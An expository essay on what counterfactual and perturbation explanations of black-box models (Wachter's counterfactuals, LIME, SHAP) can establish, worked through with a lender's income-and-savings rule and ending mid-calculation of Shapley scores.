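# What counterfactual and perturbation explanations of black-box models can establish

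## Black-box models and the questions why and how

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Developers choose the general form of such a model rather than writing out its rules, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Many XAI methods examine the trained model from outside, by changing parts of an input and reporting which changes affect the output. A loan applicant might learn from such a report that a higher income would have got her the loan. That may be all she needs to know, but it is disputed whether the report also reveals anything about how the model arrives at its outputs.

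### A function and the steps that compute it

Mathematically, a trained model is a function. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, writes it as Mθ : X → Y, where X is the space of possible inputs, Y is the space of outputs, and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In a neural network, the parameters are mainly weights, which determine how strongly each unit acts on the next. Once θ is fixed, each input has a corresponding output, and the complete mapping is the model's input-output function.

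A function's pairing of inputs with outputs is distinct from the computation that produces it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses F for the function and M for the model that computes it. In a neural network, the input passes through layers of units. Each unit combines the values it receives into a new value, called its activation for that input, and the last layer produces the output.

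A lender's model might use two figures, income and savings, and approve a loan if they add up to at least 84,000. Sara earns 60,000 and has 20,000 saved, so her total is 80,000 and she is refused. This rule fully determines the model's input-output function but not the steps that compute it. One program might add the two figures and compare the sum with 84,000. Another might subtract the income from 84,000 and check whether the savings cover the remainder. Both programs give the same output for every applicant, but for Sara the first computes 80,000 as an intermediate step and the second computes 24,000.

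Real models are rarely that simple. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, also discusses a loan-risk system, and he expects such a system to sort applicants into abstract categories that combine the inputs in nonlinear ways. One category might roughly match what people call "foolhardy". The system could place an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme in this category even if a bank employee saw nothing unusual about them.

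### Opacity with the weights in hand

Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguishes three sources of opacity: companies and states keep algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and machine-learning algorithms are hard to follow because of their character and scale. Publishing a model's weights would end the secrecy but leave the third source, which can make a model opaque even to the people who built it.

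According to Zednik, developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the examples, but training sets the parameter values, so nobody decides what any given weight should do. Knowing the values does not help much, because they interact nonlinearly, which makes it almost impossible to follow how a particular input becomes a particular output. The model's behaviour may also depend on a high-level representation that does not correspond to any single parameter. Zednik observes that developers are often the first to ask for explanations of models whose parameters they already know.

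Even small neural networks can be hard to explain. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs. They counted 941 weights and thought the network's internal state was challenging to convey. Stein (2026), in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, reports that neural networks are still widely regarded as opaque.

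Zednik and Boge both adopt the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which fits these cases. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the elements one would cite to explain it. Opacity is therefore relative to a person. A developer may have every number in the model and still not know the elements that would explain its output.

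Many people have less access to a model than its developer does. *Black-box access* means being able to choose a model's inputs and see its outputs, but not its internal states. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines it in nearly these terms and contrasts it with white-box access, which extends to weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical holder of black-box access as an external regulator or a response team that arrives after an incident. Its definition is slightly weaker because it requires only having inputs, outputs and other observable behaviour, so someone with a file of old loan decisions would qualify. That person could study only the cases in the file, whereas an investigator who can choose inputs can run experiments.

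A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model produced by a separate method that leaves the model unchanged. Some post-hoc methods require more than black-box access. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, works backwards through a network's activations and weights to produce a heat map of the parts of an image most responsible for its classification. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) chooses to focus on models that are open to inspection but hard to understand because they are complex. An outsider can use only the post-hoc methods that work from queries alone.

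### Three things to explain

Sara's case contains at least three possible targets of explanation. The first is her own refusal, which is a single output. The second is the whole input-output function, which determines which combinations of income and savings lead to approval. The third is who repays loans, which is a fact outside the model. The lender wants to know this, and it uses the model hoping to approve those people.

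An explanation can correctly show why a loan was refused and still give no evidence about who repays. Sara's refusal follows from the rule and her total of 80,000, whether or not people with that total tend to default. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a believer in astrology who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The believer may well not have trusted that person if they had a different star sign, but this is a fact about the believer and not evidence that Capricorns are reliable.

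Räz describes the gap as one between understanding *of* a model and understanding *with* a model. Boge considers it the central difficulty in scientific uses of XAI, since scientists ultimately want to understand the phenomenon, and a method may give them a modest grasp of the model but no understanding of the phenomenon. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* is more hopeful. It draws on biomedical applications to argue that post-hoc methods can generate new hypotheses about the world without complete transparency about mechanisms, provided that researchers treat the explanations as approximations and validate them empirically. The argument depends heavily on this condition, because an explanation of the lender's model might suggest that savings matter for repayment, but only repayment records could confirm it.

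The second target also raises a question about origins. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an output from why it computes one function rather than another. His example is face recognition systems that worked well on light-skinned faces and much worse on dark-skinned ones. Researchers traced the gap to training data made up mostly of light-skinned faces, and more representative data narrowed it considerably. This kind of explanation requires information about the training data, which black-box access does not provide.

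### Zednik's four questions

Zednik uses David Marr's 1982 scheme for explaining vision and other information processing to sort out who needs which explanation. Marr distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the physical system it happens. Zednik pairs these questions with the people around a model and with XAI methods. These methods include LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple linear formula, and LORE, which does something similar with decision rules.

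| Question | What an answer provides | Who mainly asks | Methods Zednik assigns to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | The function from input states to output states | Operators, such as bank tellers who enter the data | Heat maps, LIME, LORE |
| Why does it do that? | The regularity in the environment that the function tracks | Staff who act on the output, regulators, loan applicants, people whose data went into training | Heat maps, LIME, LORE |
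| How does it do that? | The states and transitions between input and output | Developers | Feature-detector identification, diagnostic classifiers |
| Where does this happen? | The physical components that carry out the steps | Developers, especially hardware engineers | Feature-detector identification, in some cases |

Zednik uses "why" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. He illustrates it with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks. It sorted the pictures correctly, but only because the friendly tanks were photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the answer to "why" was the weather. A heat map would probably have shown this by highlighting the clouds. Zednik describes answering such questions as "looking out" at the environment, and he thinks most people affected by a model need this kind of answer.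 A loan applicant, for example, has more use for knowing that her low income counted against her than for knowing which data structure stored it.

To answer how-questions, investigators look instead at what happens inside the network. In one study that Zednik discusses, Bau and co-workers found units in an image-generating network that responded to trees. By switching such units on or off, they could control whether trees appeared in the network's pictures of churches. In another, Hupkes and co-workers examined networks that read arithmetic expressions from left to right, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out each bracket as it closes (2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1), or it could keep a running total and flip signs as needed (5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1). Just after the symbol 3, the first strategy requires the network to hold −1 and the second requires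 it to hold 6. Hupkes and co-workers fed the activations into secondary networks, called diagnostic classifiers, to read off the value held at each moment, and the readings fitted the running total better. Zednik cautions that a diagnostic classifier gives no obvious means of changing the network's behaviour and is useful only to investigators who already have candidate strategies in mind.

### What counts as an answer

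A *how-question* asks which internal steps or parts turn the input into the output. In Zednik's terms, an answer lists mediating states, s₁ to sₙ, and the transitions that connect them. It is correct only if the model actually passes through those states, even if another route would lead to the same output. The answer need not go down to individual weights, which Zednik thinks are only rarely worth citing. For the lender's model, "it adds the two figures and compares the sum with 84,000" answers a how-question and is true of only one of the two programs above. "It approves totals of 84,000 or more" is true of both, but it describes the function rather than the steps.

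A narrower *why-question* than Zednik's is more useful for judging methods that work from outside the model: which inputs made the model give this output rather than another? Räz shows how much the contrast at the end narrows the question. "Why did this applicant get this prediction?" covers the entire history that led to the prediction. Adding "rather than an approval" limits the question to those properties of F that separate refusals from approvals. The question narrows further if Sara cares only about figures close to her own, such as an income of 64,000 with the same savings, which would have brought approval. It then becomes "which nearby inputs lead to approval?" This is no longer grammatically a why-question, but Räz still counts it as explanatory because answering it requires information about the region around her figures in which the output stays the same.

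Published work does not always keep to these definitions. Wachter and colleagues do. They propose *counterfactual explanations*, statements that the output would have been different if named inputs had had other named values, and they say that these "do not attempt to convey the logic involved". Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, also treat counterfactuals as answers to "why not" questions, but they describe global counterfactuals, which go beyond individual cases, as shedding light on "a system's overall reasoning process". *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a global explanation as concerning "how a model behaves across the input space", where "how" refers to the function.

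Karimi (2026) disagrees most sharply with Zednik, in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*. Karimi sorts XAI methods under "What?" for the data, "How?" for the model and "Why (not)?" for single decisions. Karimi puts counterfactual explanations under "Why (not)?" and LIME under "How?", whereas Zednik had put LIME under "what" and "why". SHAP also goes under "How?". Like LIME, it produces *attribution scores*, numbers that show how much each input feature contributed to a particular output.

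Some of this is only a matter of words. Under "How?", Karimi lists the question of how the model transforms inputs into outputs, which could mean either which output goes with each input or what steps the model takes to produce it. But Karimi also writes that attribution and related methods help to uncover "the pathways within *f* that drive model predictions". That is a claim about the steps, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how we label the questions.

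Zednik holds that how-questions "can only be answered by 'looking inside'". This is true by definition if it means that black-box access does not show the intermediate states. But cognitive scientists, whose practice Zednik takes as his guide, build models of mental processes they cannot observe directly and test many of them against behaviour. Evidence about inputs and outputs might similarly support one account of a model's steps over another. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, doubt that current practice achieves this. They argue that XAI's divide-and-conquer methods fail to show how trained systems work as a whole, and that researchers should look for mechanisms instead.

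Suppose an auditor can submit any combination of income and savings to the lender's model, as often as she likes. With a few queries, she can find that another 4,000 would have changed Sara's result, and with enough of them she can trace the whole boundary between refusal and approval. Has she learned anything about how the model reaches its outputs? If not, what has she explained?

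## How counterfactual explanations are found and what they state

An auditor who discovers that another 4,000 would have changed Sara's result has found a counterfactual explanation. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Martens and Provost's 2014 work on text. Martens and Provost explained why a model had labelled a website as adult content by listing the words whose removal would have changed the label.

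Wachter and colleagues applied the idea to tables of personal data. They wanted an explanation to help someone like Sara understand the decision, give her grounds for contesting it, and show her what she could change to get a better result next time. Such an explanation holds every input it does not name constant. Ideally, the new values of the named inputs differ as little as possible from the old ones, so finding them requires a search.

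### Searching for the nearest approval

Training adjusts a model's weights while the examples stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for an altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ sets the weight of the first term, and the search raises it step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point better than its immediate surroundings but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

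For d, they suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), then adding up the results. The MAD of income is the median of the absolute differences between applicants' incomes and the median income. A change of 4,000 therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely.

Suppose the MADs are 20,000 for income and 5,000 for savings. Raising Sara's income by 4,000 gives a distance of 4,000 / 20,000 = 0.2, and raising her savings by 4,000 gives 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.8. The search therefore changes only her income, and the lender tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of 64,000.

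A yes or no gives this kind of search no direction to follow, so suppose it can use Sara's total, in thousands, as a score with a target of 84. If her income rises by z thousand, the sum to minimise is λ(z − 4)² + z/20, which is smallest at z = 4 − 1/(40λ). The result is an increase of 3,750 with λ = 0.1 and 3,975 with λ = 1. As λ grows, the increase approaches 4,000 but never reaches it, so someone has to round it up and query the model again to confirm the approval.

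Wachter and colleagues used an optimiser that follows gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. Computing gradients exactly usually requires more than black-box access. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) note in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that other search methods only need to query the model. Both approaches produce a statement about inputs and outputs.

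### The choice of distance

The lender might instead compute the MADs from a group of pensioners whose incomes are similar but whose savings vary a lot. The MAD might then be 5,000 for income and 20,000 for savings. Or the lender might drop the scaling and add up the squared changes.

| Change to Sara's figures | Distance with MADs of 20,000 (income) and 5,000 (savings) | Distance with MADs of 5,000 (income) and 20,000 (savings) | Sum of squared changes, in thousands |
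|---|---|---|---|
| Income up 4,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Savings up 4,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 |
| Both up 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

Sara's explanation is about her income under the first distance, her savings under the second, and both under the third. The model is the same each time, and it treats a unit of income exactly like a unit of savings.

Wachter and colleagues saw a similar effect in their network for predicting law students' grades. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7, an entrance exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search found that the prediction would have been average if the student had a grade-point average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Grade-point averages normally stop at around 4, but they span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an unrealistic change in them is numerically small. With the MAD-scaled distance,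 the search kept the grade-point average at 2.7 and changed the exam score to 34.9.

Wachter and colleagues call their distance a sensible first choice that others should adapt to the task. They add that philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure closeness between possible worlds. They think several different counterfactuals would be more informative in many situations than the single closest one.

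### Further demands on the search

Later methods add requirements. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) mentions a review of sixty methods and lists the properties that designers commonly want. A counterfactual should be near the original data and change only a few features. It should also be plausible, for example by lying where the training data are dense, and actionable, so it should not require someone to become younger.

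The MAD-scaled distance already favours counterfactuals that change few features. To keep counterfactuals plausible, Wachter and colleagues restricted variables to the range of the training data when they explained a diabetes model. Another method does so by steering the search towards typical examples of the desired class. DiCE, a widely used program, returns a varied set of counterfactuals.

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) define an explanation as a set of inputs that changes the decision when all of them change but not when only some do. This test replaces closeness. Their example is a system that flags a card payment at a casino abroad. If the system would have let the payment through from the cardholder's home country, the location explains the flag. If it would also have let through a more typical purchase abroad, the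 type of purchase explains the flag too, and the decision has two correct explanations. Checking that no smaller set would change the decision takes extra queries, since a set of three inputs has six smaller combinations to test.

These requirements all reflect what people want from an explanation, but they can hide facts about the model. For example, if the search is not allowed to change age, an applicant cannot learn from it that her age counted against her.

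### What the queries verify

The lender's statement to Sara depends on two outputs. The model refuses an applicant with an income of 60,000 and savings of 20,000, and it approves one with an income of 64,000 and the same savings. Anyone with black-box access can check both outputs, and if the model is deterministic and has not changed since, the check shows whether the statement is true.

Checking the counterfactual against the model establishes very little beyond the two outputs. A model that approved incomes of exactly 64,000 and no others would pass the same check. The two outputs also don't show whether higher savings would have helped, or whether 64,000 is the closest approval. Confirming that it is the closest means ruling out every nearer combination of inputs, which requires either many more queries or some knowledge of the function's shape.

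Wachter and colleagues point out that, in discrimination cases, a decision depended on race if the closest counterfactual changes the person's race, but race may still have mattered even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In the law school data, a single network scored all the students, yet the counterfactuals for black students with low predictions changed their race to white, while those for white students left their race unchanged.

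White and d'Avila Garcez conclude from such gaps that counterfactual instances explain little by themselves. In their example, Mr Jones earns $32,000 and learns that he would have got a loan if he earned $35,000. His salary may have no effect on the decision until it reaches exactly $35,000, or $34,000 might have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. He does not learn which inputs mattered most or how they interact. They argue that no physicist would accept a list of instances in place of the governing equation.

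CLEAR is a program based on the philosopher James Woodward's view that a causal explanation needs a generalisation showing how the outcome varies with its causes. It treats the input features as causes of the model's output, so its explanations include an approximately true equation linking the two and counterfactuals that follow from that equation. CLEAR generates variations on a person's data, queries the model on each and fits an equation to the results. It also finds actual counterfactuals and reports how well the equation predicts them. In one example, a neural network gave a person a probability of 0.26 of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised the network's output to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61, so CLEAR reported an error of 0.04.

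For the lender's model, the ideal equation is the rule itself, and Sara could work out any counterfactual from it. Equations for real models hold only near the person's data and may contain terms that few customers could follow. White and d'Avila Garcez accept this, and suggest that a bank customer may only want to know which features had the most effect. Even a perfect equation would describe only the function the model computes, not the steps it takes to compute it. But White and d'Avila Garcez's criticism holds against anyone who offers Sara a single counterfactual as an account of how the model treats people like her. If she only asks which nearby figures would have brought approval, 64,000 is a correct but incomplete answer.

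### Approvals with no examples behind them

A trained classifier gives an output for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. It may therefore approve inputs in small, isolated regions that no real case supports. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. A counterfactual in one of these isolated regions is unjustified.

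To look for pockets, they drew a ball around each test case that reached the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class. They sampled many points inside the ball, kept those that the model put in the other class, and grouped neighbouring points into clusters. They checked which clusters connected to training examples, searching further out where necessary. They tested random forests, which combine many decision trees, on four datasets, and a second type of classifier on one of them. The share of cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby ranged from 29% for the second classifier on Boston housing data to 81% for a random forest on reoffending data.

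These figures show that pockets are common, but they don't measure how often search methods return counterfactuals from them. Laugel and colleagues also tested three published methods on the cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The share of justified results was as low as 63% on a small dataset of iris flowers, but between 94% and 98% on the reoffending data, where pockets were most common.

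An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model. If the lender's model had a pocket of approval around an income of 61,300, Sara would get the loan with that income and her present savings. Telling her to aim for that income would be bad advice, though, because she could be refused if she earned slightly more. An outside auditor could not use this test to recognise the pocket, because the test requires the training data.

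Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, consider systems in which a pretrained encoder turns an image or a text into a numerical representation and a classifier head divides the space of representations into classes. They argue that where the head places the boundary between classes affects how far away the nearest counterfactual is and whether a feasible one exists.

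### Training a model to mislead the search

Researchers call the changes a person could make to get a better decision *recourse*, and they usually measure how difficult these changes are by the distance between the person's data and the counterfactual. An auditor might compare the average distance for women whom a lender has refused with that for refused men. Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could pass this audit.

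Researchers trained a neural network together with a small change to the input, called δ. In one example, δ altered a man's age by half a year. The training rewarded accurate predictions and counterfactuals that required equally large changes from both groups when the search started from people's real data. It also rewarded counterfactuals that required only small changes from the favoured group when the search started from their data plus δ. A lender could then add δ to favoured applicants' data and offer them an easier way to reverse a rejection, while an auditor who searched from the real data would see equal treatment.

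Slack and colleagues tried this attack against four search methods, using German credit data, with women as the protected group, and data about violent crime in US communities, with mostly black communities as the protected group. On the crime data, the search of Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals at an average distance of 35.68 for the protected group and 35.31 for the other. Adding δ before the search cut the other group's average to 1.76, about a twentieth of what it had been. In the other seven combinations of method and dataset, the distance fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 4.5. The manipulated networks were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one.

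The counterfactuals that the auditor saw did change the model's output, but they wrongly appeared to be the closest available. Because Slack and colleagues measured both distances from people's original data, their results show that much closer approvals existed and that the ordinary search had stopped in a local minimum before reaching them.

Wachter and colleagues had recommended random starting points partly for this reason. On the crime data, a random start reduced the advantage against their method from a factor of 20.1 to 4.3. Starting from the person's data plus random noise reduced it to 1.2, though that network's accuracy was only 75.3%. Searching over fewer features also helped, as did using smaller networks, though these were considerably less accurate. The attack works against searches that improve a candidate step by step, and the lender has to know which method the auditor will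 use. Slack and colleagues tried it only on neural networks.

*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a risk that arises even if nobody has tampered with the model. A complex model may allow thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so a company can keep searching until it finds one that suits it. The paper compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A lender that would rather not mention age could report a true counterfactual about debt instead. Checking the outputs would not expose this, because the problem is what the lender left out.

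### Changing the data and changing the world

The search raises Sara's income to 64,000 and leaves her other inputs unchanged. In practice, her income and savings affect each other. If she takes a better-paid job and spends 3,000 of her savings on the move, she will have an income of 64,000 and savings of 17,000, and the model will refuse her again. If she stays where she is and saves a quarter of any extra earnings, a raise of 3,200 will add 800 to her savings, and the model will approve her.

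Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the inputs as independent, and defend this choice. Counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their records. If the lender typed 60,000 when Sara's income was really 64,000, correcting the mistake changes only that number. They also doubt that companies could build accurate causal models of their customers' lives and explain them to the public.

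The defence works for contesting a decision, but it is less convincing when the lender offers the counterfactual as advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and co-workers, as reported by White and d'Avila Garcez, propose searching for the least burdensome set of *actions* that would bring about the desired decision. This approach, called causal recourse, requires a structural causal model, a set of equations showing how each of a person's features depends on the others. With such a model, the search could take Sara's moving costs into account. But the equations must be at least approximately true, and Karimi and co-workers concede that the true ones are rarely known.

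Querying the model more often cannot establish what causes outcomes outside it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that we can directly observe what a computer system does when its inputs change, but this need not reveal anything about causes outside the system. Shmueli and colleagues add that the model's links between inputs and predictions come from correlations in the training data, which may not reflect how the world works. If Sara borrowed 4,000 from her sister for the week of her application, the model would approve her, but she would be no more likely to repay.

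*Counterfactuals Without Worlds*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues more generally that many counterfactual explanations are more under-specified than false. Finding an input that changes the output answers a question about the model, but someone who presents that input as an explanation or as advice also has to address what could really have been different, why it would have mattered, and for whom. According to the paper, explanations commonly omit the relevant range of alternatives, hold fixed features that depend causally on one another, and fail to account for the person and institution supposed to use them.

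The proposed remedy is a "counterfactual contract" that spells out the missing assumptions. For Sara, it might specify that the contrast is between refusal and approval of this loan, and that the alternatives are incomes she could realistically earn within a year. It would also specify whether her savings are assumed to stay the same, which actions count (perhaps a pay rise, but not a loan from her sister), how long the lender will keep its present rule, and what the lender owes her if she reaches 64,000 and the model still refuses. The lender would have to supply these terms because the model's input-output function doesn't contain them.

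### Recourse or understanding

Wachter and colleagues thought one counterfactual could serve all three of their aims, but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that the aims can conflict. They imagine a 65-year-old whose loan application a model rejects, mostly because of age. One counterfactual is that the applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger. This gives the main reason for the decision, but nobody can act on it. Another is that the applicant would have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. This gives them something to work towards but hides the main reason for the rejection.

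Those who put recourse first would give the applicant the second. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, whom Sullivan and Kasirzadeh quote, value recourse because it gives people the power to reverse harmful decisions across a range of circumstances. To make good long-term plans, people need to know, among other things, a lender's criteria. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that recourse puts the burden on the applicant even when the fault lies with the model or the bank. In their analogy, a building burns quickly because its materials broke fire regulations, yet the landlord could truthfully tell his tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture along the walls and installed several fountains.

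One view is that explanations should aim first at understanding, by identifying the few dependencies at the core of a decision. Even an impossible change can be informative here, so if the model learned to use age, the search should be free to vary it. Applicants can also use what they learn, for instance to challenge a bank that discriminates by age.

This aim does not remove the problem of distance. In their example, age was both the factor with the most weight and the one closest to the decision boundary, and they acknowledge that closeness depends on a contested measure. Sara's case has no such main reason, because the rule counts her income and savings equally. A lender aiming at understanding would have to mention both. If it reported only the nearest change under the first distance above, she would think that her income was the problem.

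### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law now gives companies a reason to consider counterfactual explanations. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but suggested that companies could offer counterfactuals anyway. The regulation does entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

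In the case decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. The company told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

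According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing only an algorithm is not sufficiently concise and intelligible. To make the information clear, it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests.

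The release presents counterfactual information as one suitable way to inform people, but it does not say that every company must provide it or that a single counterfactual would be enough. The phrase "the extent to which a variation" would have changed the result suggests something broader than one pair of inputs. If Sara's lender told her only that an income of 64,000 would have brought approval, she still wouldn't know that it had used her savings.

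## How perturbation scores are computed and what they measure

A lender could mention both of Sara's inputs by giving her a score for each. Methods that compute such scores from queries alone rely on *perturbation*, deliberately changing an input to see whether the output changes. They query the model on many altered inputs and combine the results into one number per feature. LIME and SHAP, the best known of these methods, differ in which inputs they try and how they combine the results.

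### LIME's local formula

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME divides an input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then removes random selections of these parts to make altered copies, and queries the model on each copy. For a loan application, the copies might have different salaries or debts.

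Copies that resemble the original count for more. If x is the original and z is a copy, the weight of z is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then fits a linear formula g to the model's outputs f(z) by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ records which parts of the original are present in z. The user limits how many parts g may use, and the coefficients of g are the scores. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

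The scores can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

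The choice of σ can determine whether a feature's score is zero. Suppose σ is so small that only copies within 1,000 of each of Sara's figures carry much weight. Their totals lie between 78,000 and 82,000, so the lender's model rejects them all. The best-fitting formula is therefore flat, and income and savings both score zero. With a larger σ, some approved copies also affect the fit, and both scores normally become positive.

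LIME's scores can also vary between runs because it samples at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that the weights made it fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that sampling makes LIME's explanations uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that no selection of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, and that a linear formula may not fit a model that is highly nonlinear even close to the original. LIME can report how well g matches the sampled outputs, so users can at least notice a poor fit.

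### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the contributors. In SHAP, the features are the contributors and the output is what they produce. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the model's output when it receives the applicant's own values for the features in S but not for the others. The score of feature i is

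φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The fraction weights these changes so that φᵢ is the average change over all the orders in which one could add the features one at a time. With two features there are two orders, so each change has a weight of ½.

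Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one contribution per feature, only this one has three properties they considered desirable:

- The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with every feature absent (local accuracy).
- A feature that is missing from the input scores zero (missingness).
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall (consistency).

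The formula requires a lot of computation even with 20 features, which form more than a million sets. Kernel SHAP, a version that works for any model, estimates the scores from a sample of sets. Like LIME, it fits a linear formula by weighted regression, but it uses different weights. With ten features, a set that keeps one or nine of the applicant's values has a weight of 0.1, and a set that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. An input that shares only one value with the applicant therefore counts as much as one that shares nine. LIME is meant to describe the model near the applicant, whereas SHAP's scores also depend on the model's outputs for people quite unlike her.

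SHAP also has faster versions for particular kinds of model, such as Tree SHAP for decision trees. The most widely recognised implementation is the Python library shap, according to *midr* (2025), a paper on another way of interpreting black-box models.

### Filling in the absent features

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP has to substitute values for the features it removes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three ways of doing this. The first takes the values from a single reference input, the baseline. The second averages the model's output over values from many reference inputs. The third also averages, but only over cases that match the applicant on the features that were not removed. The second and third methods are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent of one another, which income and savings are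 not. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the third way, but suggest treating the features as independent to simplify the calculation.

Even the choice of a single baseline matters. Suppose the lender compares Sara with one of two approved applicants. One has an income of 70,000 and savings of 15,000, and the other has an income of 50,000 and savings of 35,000. For both, income and savings total 85,000. In the table, an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.

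| Values taken from Sara | Baseline of 70,000 and 15,000 | Baseline of 50,000 and 35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Total 85,000, output 1 | Total 85,000, output 1 |
| Income only | Total 75,000, output 0 | Total 95,000, output 1 |
| Savings only | Total 90,000, output 1 | Total 70,000, output 0 |
| Both | Total 80,000, output 0 | Total 80,000, output 0 |
| **Score for income** | **−1** | **0** |
| **Score for savings** | **0** | **−1** |

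With the first baseline, Sara's income scores −1 and her savings score 0. With the second, the scores are reversed, and averaging over both baselines gives each feature −½. The lender's rule is the same throughout, and another 4,000 in either income or savings would get her the loan. A savings score of zero means only that replacing the baseline applicant's savings with Sara's made no difference, not that her savings were irrelevant.

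### Two rules with the same scores

Choosing a baseline carefully does not solve every problem. Suppose two simpler models classify income and savings as either high or low. The first model refuses an applicant only if both are low, and the second refuses if either is low. The baseline applicant has high income and high savings, so both models approve him. The applicant whose refusal we want to explain has low income and low savings.

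| Values taken from the refused applicant | Refuses only if both are low | Refuses if either is low |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Income only | 1 | 0 |
| Savings only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The score for income averages the effect of lowering income while savings are still high and the effect of lowering it once savings are low.

First model: ½ · (1 − 1) + ½ · (0 − 1) = −½

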